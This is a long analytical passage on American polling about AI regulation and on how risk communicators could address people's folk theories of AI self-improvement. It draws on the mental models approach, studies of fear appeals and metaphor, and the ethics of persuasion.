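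Mandatory testing has the same broad appeal. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database may want the government to check those answers for errors and private information, while someone who worries about an AI takeover may want the government to test for deception. High support for testing is therefore very weak evidence of what people think AI is or how they think it improves.

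Asking about a rule on self-improvement itself would distinguish between these people better. Suppose a law limited how much of its research a company could hand over to AI systems. People who hold the script theory might find the law pointless, because they don't believe AI can do research, while people who expect recursive self-improvement might consider it the most important AI law. None of the polls described here appears to have asked about such a rule.

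Researchers can use the polls to examine whether people who expect more harm from AI want more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults from a randomly recruited panel in June and July and grouped them by how often they had used AI in the past month.

| Use of AI in the past month | Expect AI to affect the US negatively over ten years | Say government has done too little to regulate AI |
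|---|---|---|
| Never | 54% | 71% |
| Once, twice or a few times | 40% | 70% |
| Many times or almost every day | 29% | 63% |

The groups differ by 25 points in how much harm they expect but by only eight in whether they want more regulation, and the eight-point difference could be due to chance in groups of this size. At least 34 percent of heavy users think the government has done too little but don't expect AI to be bad for the country. These views are compatible. Many people think medicines do more good than harm and still want the government to test them.

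However, how often people use AI is a poor guide to their folk theories. In the Searchlight Institute's survey, regular users were about as likely as everyone else to think that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. The Annenberg figures therefore show how expected harm relates to support for regulation, but not how folk theories relate to either. They suggest that the link between expected harm and support is weak, at least for a question as general as whether the government has done too little.

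An older survey suggests that expecting superintelligence is not the main reason people support a pause in AI development. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023, a few weeks after the Future of Life Institute called for a pause. Sixty-seven percent thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people. Women and older people were more skeptical of this than men and younger people, yet women supported a pause more than men did, and the oldest group supported it most. If people supported a pause mainly because they expected superintelligence, the more skeptical groups should have supported it less.

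Differences between groups can mislead because women and men, for example, also differ in other ways that affect their views of risk. The differences can also vary from poll to poll. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41 percent of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 percent of those 65 and older. In Annenberg's survey, younger people were more negative, with 47 percent of those under 30 expecting AI to have a negative impact, compared with 30 percent of those 65 and older. Fortune reports that young people were also more concerned in the AP-NORC poll. The polls used different questions. The AI Policy Institute was also the only one of the three to use opt-in panels, so its results for age groups may be less reliable than its totals.

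Rethink Priorities also found that people who expected AI to cause extinction within 50 years were more likely to support a pause. They also leaned toward regulating AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, but that relationship was not robust. People who expected AI to do more good than harm were more likely to oppose both policies. Perhaps people support a drastic measure only if they have a specific and very large danger in mind, while a general suspicion of AI, or just a habit of expecting the government to inspect things, is enough for them to support ordinary regulation.

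### What happened when the parties changed places

Rutgers University found that between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats who were confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 percent, while the share of Republicans rose from 45 to 56 percent. The national figure barely moved. This suggests that people's confidence in AI doesn't come mainly from their understanding of how it works, because then it should have changed slowly and in much the same way for both parties.

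The change of president in January 2025 is a more likely cause of these shifts than a discovery about AI, since it is hard to think of one that would reassure Republicans and alarm Democrats by about the same amount. After the change, the government's support for AI became associated with Trump, and many people probably took their cues from political elites. The survey can't prove this, because it did not ask people why their confidence had changed.

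Strict regulation did not divide the parties in the same way. In 2026, 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans wanted AI strictly regulated because of its potential risks. Nationally, 59 percent did, while 25 percent wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. At least 13 percent of Republicans must have been both confident in AI and in favor of regulating it strictly. The University of Maryland's 2025 survey, described below, found similar agreement between the parties.

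Partisan differences are much larger when a question involves the current government. Eighty percent of Democrats but 58 percent of Republicans told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI, a 22-point gap, compared with five points in the Rutgers survey. The AP-NORC poll found another 22-point gap on whether AI was developing too quickly in the United States. For some Republicans, agreeing with either statement may feel like criticizing Trump. The parties seem to be closer when pollsters ask what the rules should be without asking who has failed to make them.

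Distrust of companies is a simpler explanation for the broad support for regulation than folk theories or party cues, neither of which explains it well. In Gallup (2026), only 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent a year earlier. People who don't trust a company to behave well have a reason to want rules for it, whatever it makes and however its products improve.

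### Opinions made up on the spot

Some people who answer questions about AI policy may have no opinion until a pollster asks for one. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that surveys on such an unfamiliar subject might be collecting "pseudo-opinions". If so, it would make little sense to ask which beliefs caused those opinions.

The polls of early 2023 give some grounds for this suspicion. YouGov found that between 58 and 61 percent of Americans supported a pause in some AI research, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities found 51 percent. It told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the call for a pause and that others disagreed, whereas one of YouGov's versions mentioned more than a thousand. These differences in describing who supported the pause may have changed the results by several percentage points.

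Polls on regulation differed more. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, and 55 percent were in favor. Three months later, Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question and found 70 percent in favor. Public debate about AI had grown in the meantime, and the samples differed, so weak opinions are only one possible explanation for the gap.

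The most striking difference was that 9 percent of Monmouth's respondents expected AI to do more good than harm overall, compared with 48 percent of Rethink Priorities'. Monmouth offered fewer possible answers, which may have pushed people toward saying that the good and harm would be equal. But it also described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which Rethink Priorities suggested might have made people imagine a hostile AI with its own aims. If that is right, Monmouth's question gave respondents a folk theory that made them more pessimistic. Confirming this would require a survey that randomly assigned the two descriptions.

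In June 2026, 52 percent of Americans felt more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 50 percent a year earlier (Pew Research Center, 2026). This is weak evidence that opinions had become more settled, because the total can stay the same while many people change their minds in opposite directions. It would also stay near half if everyone chose a side each year by flipping a coin.

Annenberg has better evidence because it interviewed 1,241 of its panel members twice, about four months apart. It calculated the correlation between their first and second answers, which is 1 when the answers match perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.66 for how often people had used AI. People's forecasts for the country were nearly as consistent as their reports of their own recent behavior, which they had no need to make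 up on the spot. Some of them had probably started using AI more between interviews, which would lower the second figure.

Views on local data centers were less stable, with a correlation of 0.55, and opposition rose from 49 to 61 percent between the two interviews. Annenberg did not publish a correlation for its question about regulation. The total was steady at 65 and then 68 percent, but as with Pew's figures, the totals don't show how many individuals changed their answers.

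### What people choose after hearing both sides

Another way to deal with weak opinions is to inform people before asking what they think. For *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults from opt-in panels in summer 2025. Respondents spent about 20 minutes reading background on AI, arguments for and against several proposals, and then the proposals again before deciding.

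Under one proposal, AI programs would have to pass a test by the government or a government-verified independent body before anyone could use them for important decisions such as loans, hiring and medical coverage. Respondents rated five arguments for the proposal and five against. Between 77 and 84 percent found each supporting argument convincing, but between 59 and 69 percent also found each opposing argument convincing, including the objections that testing would slow innovation and give federal officials too much power. In the end, 79 percent favored the proposal and 20 percent opposed it.

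This is good evidence that people's support for testing isn't just due to not having heard about its drawbacks. Respondents read arguments against the proposal, and most found at least some of them convincing. They may have called both sides convincing out of politeness, but they still rated them differently. For example, 39 percent found the first supporting argument "very" convincing, compared with 20 percent for the first opposing one. Republicans favored the proposal slightly more than Democrats did, at 84 and 81 percent.

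Some of the support was lukewarm. Respondents also rated the proposal from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable". While 79 percent were in favor, 70 percent rated it above 5, so at least 9 percent of respondents supported the proposal but found it no better than tolerable. Public consultations of this kind measure how strongly people support a proposal, which a simple question about support or opposition would not.

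Two other proposals had about as much support. Seventy-eight percent would let the government audit AI programs already in use, and 74 percent would make companies disclose on request how they had trained their AI. The audit proposal came without arguments for or against it and got almost the same support as the testing proposal, which came with ten. But people probably still had the arguments about testing in mind, so this comparison can't show how the arguments affected support. To find out, the program would have had to ask a random half of its sample for their views without briefing them.

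The survey is also weaker evidence about self-improvement than about regulation in general. The briefing mentioned that some experts feared highly autonomous AI could become uncontrollable and that others thought this fear exaggerated, but none of the proposals dealt with superintelligence. The closest was a treaty to ban weapons that can fire without a human decision, which 74 percent favored. Even a careful and balanced briefing can also add to people's folk theories. Before the question about audits, respondents read that AI programs "can also change over time as they learn more" or when the company updates them. A reader could wrongly take this to mean that every chatbot's model learns while people use it.

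### Whether anyone can enforce a rule

People may consider AI dangerous, want rules for it, and still doubt that the government will make good ones. YouGov interviewed 2,064 adults in May for CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). Two-thirds thought that government policy would certainly or probably not ensure that AI is used appropriately. Republicans were divided, while most Democrats and independents were doubtful. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) cites a Fox News poll from early 2026 in which 63 percent lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

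A person who thinks that the government could regulate AI but won't, perhaps because companies have too much political influence, has good reason to support a stricter law. Someone who thinks that officials lack the skill to regulate AI well may instead fear that a strict law would be a bad one.

People can apparently doubt the government and still want it to do more. If the samples are comparable, at least a third of Americans both think that the government has done too little and doubt that it will ensure AI is used appropriately. The alternative is to leave it to companies, which people trust even less. When the AI Policy Institute made voters choose, 62 percent preferred government-led safety standards and 24 percent preferred company-led ones. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, summarizing an interview with Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center, concluded that neither the public nor AI experts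 trust the government or companies to regulate AI.

But concern about AI doesn't always lead to support for government control. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65 percent of women were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 47 percent of men. Yet in a December 2025 Fox News poll, women preferred to let the technology industry monitor itself, while men preferred Congress to take control of AI development. Voters 65 and older also preferred Congress, while younger voters preferred the industry.

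A belief in self-improvement could make people doubt that any rule would work. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, also mentioned *Terminator* when he spoke to the Associated Press. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said, adding that AI was "going to evolve". Under this folk theory, a law could do little. Someone who thinks that people still direct the process might be less frightened than Theusch but more interested in regulation, because there are people to regulate.

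Support for safety policy may not rise steadily with belief in self-improvement. People who think AI can't improve itself may see no need for a slowdown, while those who think nothing can stop self-improvement may consider a slowdown futile. Support could be highest among people in between, who expect AI to do more and more AI research but think that companies and governments still control the process. A poll that compared only believers with nonbelievers would not show this pattern.

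### Which steps lack an experiment

The evidence is strongest for question wording among the causes discussed here. The AI Policy Institute randomly assigned respondents to different versions of some questions, so differences between the people can't explain why answers differed between versions. The other surveys measured beliefs and policy views at the same time, so they can show only whether the two are correlated.

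None of these studies tested whether changing people's folk theories of self-improvement, or making AI seem more dangerous to them, changes their support for a policy or how they vote. Nor did any test whether people support rules more once they believe the government can enforce them. The closest evidence is still the pandemic lesson on exponential growth, which increased support for an emergency measure.

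A single experiment could cover several of these steps. Researchers could randomly assign people to receive one of two accurate accounts of AI research, one about the work AI systems now do and the other about the decisions people still make. They could then measure how dangerous AI seems to participants, whether participants prefer a slowdown to mandatory testing, and how important they consider AI relative to other political issues. Repeating the questions a month later would show whether these opinions lasted.

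Even if the first account increased both fear and support for a slowdown, the fear might not have caused the support. The account might have persuaded people directly, for instance by making them notice that nobody outside the company checks the work. To separate these possibilities, the researchers would also have to change how dangerous AI seems without changing what people believe about how it improves. They could tell another random group about a harmful use of AI that involves no self-improvement, such as a criminal using a chatbot to plan an attack. If that group also became more supportive of a slowdown, fear alone could explain at least part of the effect.

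## How risk communication can engage folk theories

A public agency might write a leaflet about AI self-improvement to help readers judge the subject for themselves, or to win their support for a particular law. If the agency wants to inform, the leaflet succeeds with a reader who understands it and still opposes the law, and fails with one who supports the law only because she misread a paragraph. If the agency wants to persuade, the reverse is true.

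Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin make an ethical case for informing the public. They argue that people have to decide whether to support climate policies, so they need the relevant science in a form they can understand and use. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) write as campaigners. They look for messages about AI that will get people to sign petitions or contact their representatives, because they expect weak laws unless the public demands strong ones.

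Communicators also differ in how they treat an audience's existing beliefs. According to *The Pesticide Risk Beliefs Inventory*, earlier approaches assumed that an audience knew nothing about a risk and needed only numerical estimates of it. People often call this the deficit model. The alternative is to find out what people already believe and base the communication on that. Communicators can use either approach for either aim.

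| Aim | Start from missing facts | Start from existing beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | A fact sheet on how much AI research AI now does | A leaflet that answers the theories people gave in interviews |
| Persuade | A list of alarming facts about AI | A campaign built on worries people already have, such as losing their jobs |

Supplying facts alone can fail because people fit them into the theories they already have. Someone who thinks chatbots learn from their users might read that AI led a quarter of Anthropic's research and conclude that users' conversations produced that research. Theories may also affect which policies people want. *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)* cites research in which people's beliefs about the cause of climate change predicted which policy they preferred, although this was only a correlation.

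### The mental models approach

The best-known method of working from existing beliefs dates from the 1990s. Its developers, Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001), in *Our Mental Models Approach*, complain that communicators usually ask experts what the public should hear and then pass the draft around a committee for approval. When readers miss the point, the communicators may decide that the public is stupid or hysterical. The mental models approach replaces this with five steps, which Downs, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2015), in *Behavioral Decision Research Intervention Reduces Risky Sexual Behavior*, describe in detail:

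1. Researchers map what experts know. They draw a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects, and experts correct it until they are satisfied.
2. They interview people openly, starting with requests such as "tell me about..." and asking them to elaborate on everything they say. Only later do they prompt for topics on the map that nobody has raised.
3. They survey a larger sample to learn how common each belief is, using the words that people used in the interviews.
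4. They draft a message about the gaps and mistakes that affect people's decisions.
5. They test the draft on members of its audience and revise it.

The open questions in the second step reduce the risk that an interviewer will force a theory on someone, which Bill pointed out in Kempton's study. Researchers then compare each statement with the expert map. A statement that fits nowhere on the map may be a misconception, or it may be a concern or fact the experts overlooked, in which case the researchers revise the map. Downs and colleagues report that 10 to 20 interviews with a varied group are enough to bring up 70 to 90 percent of the ideas a larger population would mention.

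Early work on radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, shows why it matters which gaps in people's knowledge a message fills. Some people knew that radon was dangerous but thought that it contaminated a house permanently, as radioactive waste might, which would leave little reason to test for it. Radon actually decays within days, so a house becomes safe once the owner stops more from getting in. A sentence about decay might have helped these people, whereas another statistic about lung cancer would not have. Bostrom, Atman and colleagues (1994), in *Evaluating Risk Communications*, compared three radon brochures by having readers think aloud, solve problems and take a true-false test that let them say how unsure they were.

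### A video about sexual health

Downs and colleagues used the approach to help teenage girls avoid sexually transmitted infections. In the interviews, most of the young women could not identify points where they might have changed the course of a sexual encounter. Many worried about whether an act was safe or risky, as if there were nothing in between, and some saw no point in condoms because they don't remove all risk. They knew a fair amount about HIV but little about other infections.

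The team's interactive video addressed each of these findings. Its stories stopped at four points, such as a kiss or a suggestion to go somewhere private, and the viewer chose what the character did next. If she had the character resist, the video paused for 30 seconds while she rehearsed what she would say herself. A picture of a scale showed risk going up and down, so that viewers could see the value of lowering it even if they could not eliminate it.

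*Interactive video behavioral intervention to reduce adolescent females' STD risk* (Downs, Murray and colleagues, 2004) reports a randomized trial of the video with 300 girls. The comparison groups got either a book with the same content or commercial brochures. Girls who saw the video were more likely to report abstaining from sex in the first three months, and they reported fewer condom failures in the next three. After six months, they were less likely to say that a doctor had diagnosed them with an infection. Laboratory tests also found less chlamydia among them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

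The result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence for the mental models approach than it seems. The book had the same content as the video, so any advantage of the video over the book came from the format, including the rehearsal, not from what the interviews had revealed. The girls who saw the video also did not gain significantly more knowledge than the others, according to *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*. That review found more than 100 papers that used the approach by early 2014, but in only 12 did researchers write a message and test it, and only five of those reported assigning people at random. All 12 found some benefit, usually in knowledge. In many of them, the researchers wrote both the message and the questions that measured its success, which gave their message an advantage.

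A girl who learns to refuse sex without a condom can protect herself, but hardly anyone can slow down an AI company alone. The relevant decisions for most people are which policies to support and how much importance to give them.

### A map of self-improvement

Suppose a message is meant to help people decide whether to support a law that sets a minimum period of testing before an AI company puts a new model to work. An expert map for this decision could start with six links:

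| If this happens | This tends to follow | What specialists dispute |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more of the research | Research speeds up | By how much, since computing power, data or good ideas may run short |
| Research speeds up | More capable models arrive sooner | Whether each generation will keep arriving faster than the last |
| Models become more capable | AI does still more of the research | Whether AI will learn to judge which ideas are worth pursuing |
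| Research speeds up | People have less time to check each model | Whether AI systems can do the checking reliably |
| A serious flaw gets past the checks | A capable model may do great harm | How likely such flaws are, and whether people could still shut the model down |
| A law sets a minimum testing period | People have more time to check | Whether rivals abroad would use the delay to get ahead |

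The first three links form a loop, which makes the process potentially recursive. The map also shows why the timing of legally required tests matters. If testing were required only before a public release, a company could use an untested model internally for months to build the next one.

The second step would be to interview people. Nobody has done this for AI self-improvement, so any choice of beliefs to address is provisional. Some common misconceptions are not worth correcting. Learning what "LLM" stands for, for example, would not change anyone's opinion of a law requiring AI testing. Two other beliefs matter more. Believing that programmers write every ability an AI has can make the law seem unnecessary, and believing that nobody can stop AI from improving itself can make the law seem useless.

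Both beliefs are partly right. Lin's table of common misconceptions about language models gives the truth in each one and a question that reveals the mistake. The first belief is right that people still direct and supervise AI research, and a useful question is who wrote the code for the latest model. The second is right that an AI system could escape human control, and the question to ask is who decides today whether to deploy a new model.

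Here is a message that only supplies facts:

> AI companies now use AI systems to build new ones. The systems write code, run experiments and sometimes lead a piece of work from a short instruction. Anthropic, a large AI company, estimates that its AI led about a quarter of its research and development in August 2026, supervised by people at the company. Specialists disagree about how much faster AI will improve as a result. A company can choose how long to test a new model before putting it to work, and a law could set a minimum.

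The other version gives nearly the same facts at about the same length, but starts from the two beliefs:

Many people think AI can do only what programmers write into it. People still supervise the work, but AI systems now help build new ones. Anthropic, a large AI company, estimates that its AI led about a quarter of its research and development in August 2026. Some people think that once AI helps improve itself, nobody can do anything about it. Specialists disagree about how much faster AI will improve, but a company can choose how long to test a new model before putting it to work, and a law could set a minimum testing time.

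Researchers could compare the two messages by randomly assigning people to read one of them or a text on an unrelated subject. Everyone would then judge a few new cases, such as a chatbot that gets better overnight or an engineer who has one afternoon to approve a model that an AI designed. Their answers would show whether they can use what they learned, and "unsure" should be one of the options. Someone who wrote neither message should write the questions. The researchers could also measure how dangerous people think AI is and whether they prefer the law to voluntary testing, but if the aim is to inform, neither a rise nor a fall in support for the law would count as success.

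Such a trial would need nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two groups, assuming about half of people give a certain answer. Detecting a ten-point difference would take about 400 people per group. A second round of questions a month later would be worthwhile because the version that starts from beliefs repeats two mistaken claims, and some readers may later remember the claims and forget the corrections.

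### What to say when experts disagree

Specialists don't know whether AI progress will keep accelerating, but risk communicators can explain what the dispute is about and what evidence would settle it. For example, they could say that some researchers expect each generation of AI to speed up work on the next. Those researchers would have reason to change their minds if AI did more and more of the research but progress stayed at the same speed. Others expect shortages of chips or ideas to slow the process down. They would have reason to reconsider if comparable improvements kept arriving faster even though companies had no more computing power.

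This gives readers something to look for in the news, unlike simply telling them that experts disagree. It also helps them separate disputes about facts from disputes about values. Two researchers may agree that the chance of losing control of AI is 5 percent and still disagree about whether to slow its development, because one thinks faster medical progress is worth the risk. No experiment would settle that disagreement, and readers are as entitled to an opinion on it as the researchers are.

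Describing both sides can mislead if it makes them look equally common. Very few of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed dismissed recursive self-improvement, so a message that gave dismissal half the space would misrepresent that group. However, nobody knows the exact proportions among researchers as a whole, so there is no basis for including them in a message.

### Whoever draws the map

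A serious objection to the mental models approach is that the people who draw the expert map decide what the public is supposed to learn. The approach assumes that experts understand a risk more accurately than the public does. On self-improvement, the experts who know most work for companies with a financial interest in how the risk is described. If they drew the map, it might show a slowdown only as a threat to competitiveness. A map drawn by campaigners for a slowdown might leave out the diseases that faster research could cure. Either group could then survey the public, find that it "lacks knowledge", and write a leaflet that is accurate but pushes readers towards the group's own position.

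Researchers can partly answer this objection by using the interviews to correct the map. If people keep asking who will own the companies that build superintelligence, and the map omits ownership, the researchers have to add it or explain why they left it out. They can also publish the map and have people on opposite sides of the dispute draw it together, marking the links they can't agree on. A message written without a map would still not be neutral, because anyone who writes a leaflet chooses what to include, whether or not they write down their reasons.

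The problem remains because someone still has to decide which public concerns are relevant and which are mistakes. Even two opposing teams may share an assumption that most of the public rejects, such as that companies should be building superintelligence at all. The approach does make these choices visible, so outsiders can challenge them.

### Metaphors and explanations

Communicators often hope that the right metaphor will do much to change how people understand a risk. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read about rising crime in an invented city. Some read that crime was a beast and others that it was a virus, but both groups saw the same statistics. In one experiment, 71 percent of the beast group proposed stronger law enforcement, compared with 54 percent of the virus group. Hardly anyone thought the metaphor had influenced them.

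Gerard Steen and colleagues (2014) ran four follow-up experiments, adding versions without a metaphor, and found that the metaphor made no difference. People moved toward enforcement after reading about the crime wave, with or without a metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with new experiments in which the metaphor did have an effect, and argued that public opinion on crime had changed in the meantime. The effect probably exists under some conditions, but it is too fragile to assume that calling self-improvement an "explosion" rather than "growth" will change which policies people support.

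More recent evidence on AI also suggests that wording alone does little. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Half the texts described the systems in human terms, such as saying that they "think", and half gave the same facts without such language. The wording made no substantial difference to people's views on losing control of AI, on safety testing or on AI's effect on society. The video that presented language models as companions did change people's beliefs about AI minds, but it differed in its claims about what AI is for as well as in its wording. Hou and colleagues tested only one reading, so years of human-like language could still have an effect.

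Another idea is to have people do the explaining. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked Americans to explain step by step how policies such as a trading system for carbon emissions would work. Afterwards, people rated their own understanding lower and took more moderate positions. Listing reasons for their position did not have this effect. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) ran three replications, with 306, 405 and 343 participants, and could not reproduce the most important result. Explaining a policy again made people less sure that they understood it, but their positions did not become more moderate.

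Lower confidence may be a worthwhile result for a communicator who wants to inform. A person who tries to explain how a slowdown would work may notice that she doesn't know who would inspect the data centers. She might still support a slowdown but become more interested in how the government would enforce it.

### What alarming messages do

Critics have long argued that warnings about human extinction distract people from harm that AI is already doing, such as spreading misinformation or reproducing social biases. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read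 none.

The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second study, readers of these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the larger third study, readers rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

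This is good evidence that one kind of worry doesn't displace the other in a person's mind, at least for a few minutes. But the critics were also concerned about newspapers, research funders and legislators, whose space, money and time are limited. A newspaper that prints an article about extinction may have to drop one about biased hiring software, even if its readers could worry about both.

Longer texts can have stronger effects, though not always the ones a campaigner wants. Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people excerpts from articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, these readers took a less positive view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing can make AI safe. The evidence on whether they became more afraid of losing control of AI was inconclusive. Mandatory testing is one of the most popular AI policies, so a warning that makes people doubt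 testing could weaken support for a rule the warning's author favors. It could also make people want something stricter. Hou and colleagues did not ask about policies. They also had no control group, so some answers may have changed because people answered similar questions twice.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on an hour-long event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who believes that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, gave a short talk, and Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of people did not change their answer. The median makes the change look larger, because it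 rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range.

The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. Kestin and Soares interpret this as people updating their beliefs and feeling clearer about them. But hearing one side's best-known advocate for an hour, even with a skeptical host, may leave newcomers more confident than the state of the debate justifies. The audience had also chosen to attend, the study had no control group, and one of the paper's two authors gave the talk.

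To study what would move people to act, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages about AI in October 2025. The messages came from a list of 18, and respondents picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk did worst overall. Making people choose prevented them from calling every message important. But the scores only rank the messages against each other. They don't measure whether any message, first or last, persuades people or gets them to act.

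Their own focus groups give a reason for caution about using job loss as a theme. Participants cared deeply about losing work to AI but rarely saw it as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Even the theme people find most compelling can therefore fail to prompt political action.

### Fear without a workable response

In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain when fear leads to action. In this model, people who hear a warning first judge whether the threat is serious and whether it applies to them. If they think the threat is minor or doesn't apply to them, they ignore the warning. If they are frightened, they judge whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. If they believe both, they try to reduce the danger. Otherwise, they try to reduce their fear by denying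 the danger, avoiding the subject or turning against whoever warned them.

Warnings about recursive self-improvement easily fail both parts of the second judgment. They describe an enormous threat and usually recommend government action, which no individual can bring about. A person may then dismiss the threat as science fiction, or accept it and become fatalistic, like the truck driver who said he could do nothing to control AI. Witte's model suggests adding a response that people believe in. Both versions of the message above end by mentioning a law for this reason, but that will not reassure a reader who thinks Congress never passes anything.

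Trippenbach and colleagues explain the poor performance of extinction messages differently. They draw on terror management theory, according to which reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and existing worldview. If Witte is right, adding a believable response should make extinction messages do much better. If the mention of death is the problem, adding a response should help less. Researchers could test the two explanations by adding a response to half of the extinction messages and half of the messages about jobs.

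Research on other subjects suggests that frightening messages are less likely to backfire than one might expect from either theory. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined the results of 127 papers. It found that such messages generally worked, worked better when they told people what to do, and did not backfire under any condition it examined. But many of the studies concerned health, where a person can act alone by quitting smoking or getting vaccinated, so they are weaker evidence about a danger that people can only reduce together.

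Communicators can follow Witte's advice only as far as honesty allows. Telling people that a phone call to their senator will keep AI under control might reduce denial, but there is no good evidence that the claim is true. Communicators could more defensibly explain what one call can do, such as add to a count that the senator's staff keep, and admit that the outcome depends on many other people.

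### Who people believe

AI companies employ the people best placed to observe self-improvement, but much of the public distrusts these companies. Trippenbach and colleagues cite surveys of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which 42 percent thought that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33 percent thought they did. A company's statement that its AI is under control will therefore reassure few people. People may be more willing to believe its warnings, since more Americans considered such warnings sincere than considered them marketing.

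In the 2018 survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, about half of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public interest, more than in most companies. But people who trust academics to build AI may not trust them to explain it, and academics usually can't see the experiments at the center of the current dispute. Evaluators such as METR have had some access, but few people outside the field have heard of them. A company engineer and a well-known critic of the company could instead sign a joint statement, limited to what they both accept. Readers would not have to trust either of them very much, because each would have a reason to object to the other's exaggerations.

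A messenger doesn't have to be an expert. Trippenbach and colleagues point to research going back to the 1940s in which conversations with respected members of a community influenced voters more than the mass media did. A union representative or a teacher might be more persuasive than a professor when explaining AI research, but also when passing on a mistake. Issues in Science and Technology's *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* notes that people overestimate how well they understand one another, especially when their backgrounds differ. An engineer who says that a model "trains its successor" may not realize that some listeners imagine a conversation between two robots.

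### The ethics of persuasion

Persuasion is not wrong in itself, and democracy depends on it, but the strategy that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend shows where it becomes ethically difficult. They take the risk of extinction seriously, but they propose talking about jobs and children instead because messages about extinction scored so poorly. They argue that concern about these issues would make AI more important to voters and create demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks.

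Campaigners who worry mainly about an AI takeover can defend emphasizing job losses and harm to children, since both are real concerns and political coalitions often include people who want the same law for different reasons. A parent who wants safer chatbots loses nothing if the same law also makes a takeover less likely. But the two goals may require different laws. A rule on chatbots for teenagers would do almost nothing about AI systems that carry out research inside a company. A campaign that won such a rule but cared mainly about those systems would have to choose between disappointing its supporters and leaving its own main concern unaddressed.

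Using psychological biases is harder to defend. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and they recommend vivid stories of harm from AI, "regardless of how common they may be". They acknowledge that such stories can make people think a tragedy is more common than it is. A campaign could tell the same story and give the best available estimate of how often such harm occurs, or say that nobody knows, though the story might then persuade fewer people.

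A campaign that has to hide why it chose a message is relying on its audience not to understand its reasons. A useful test is whether the campaign could explain its choice without losing the audience's support. "We talk about jobs because we think you should care about them" passes easily. "We talk about jobs because you ignored us when we talked about extinction" might also pass if the campaign said it openly and explained what each proposed law would do.
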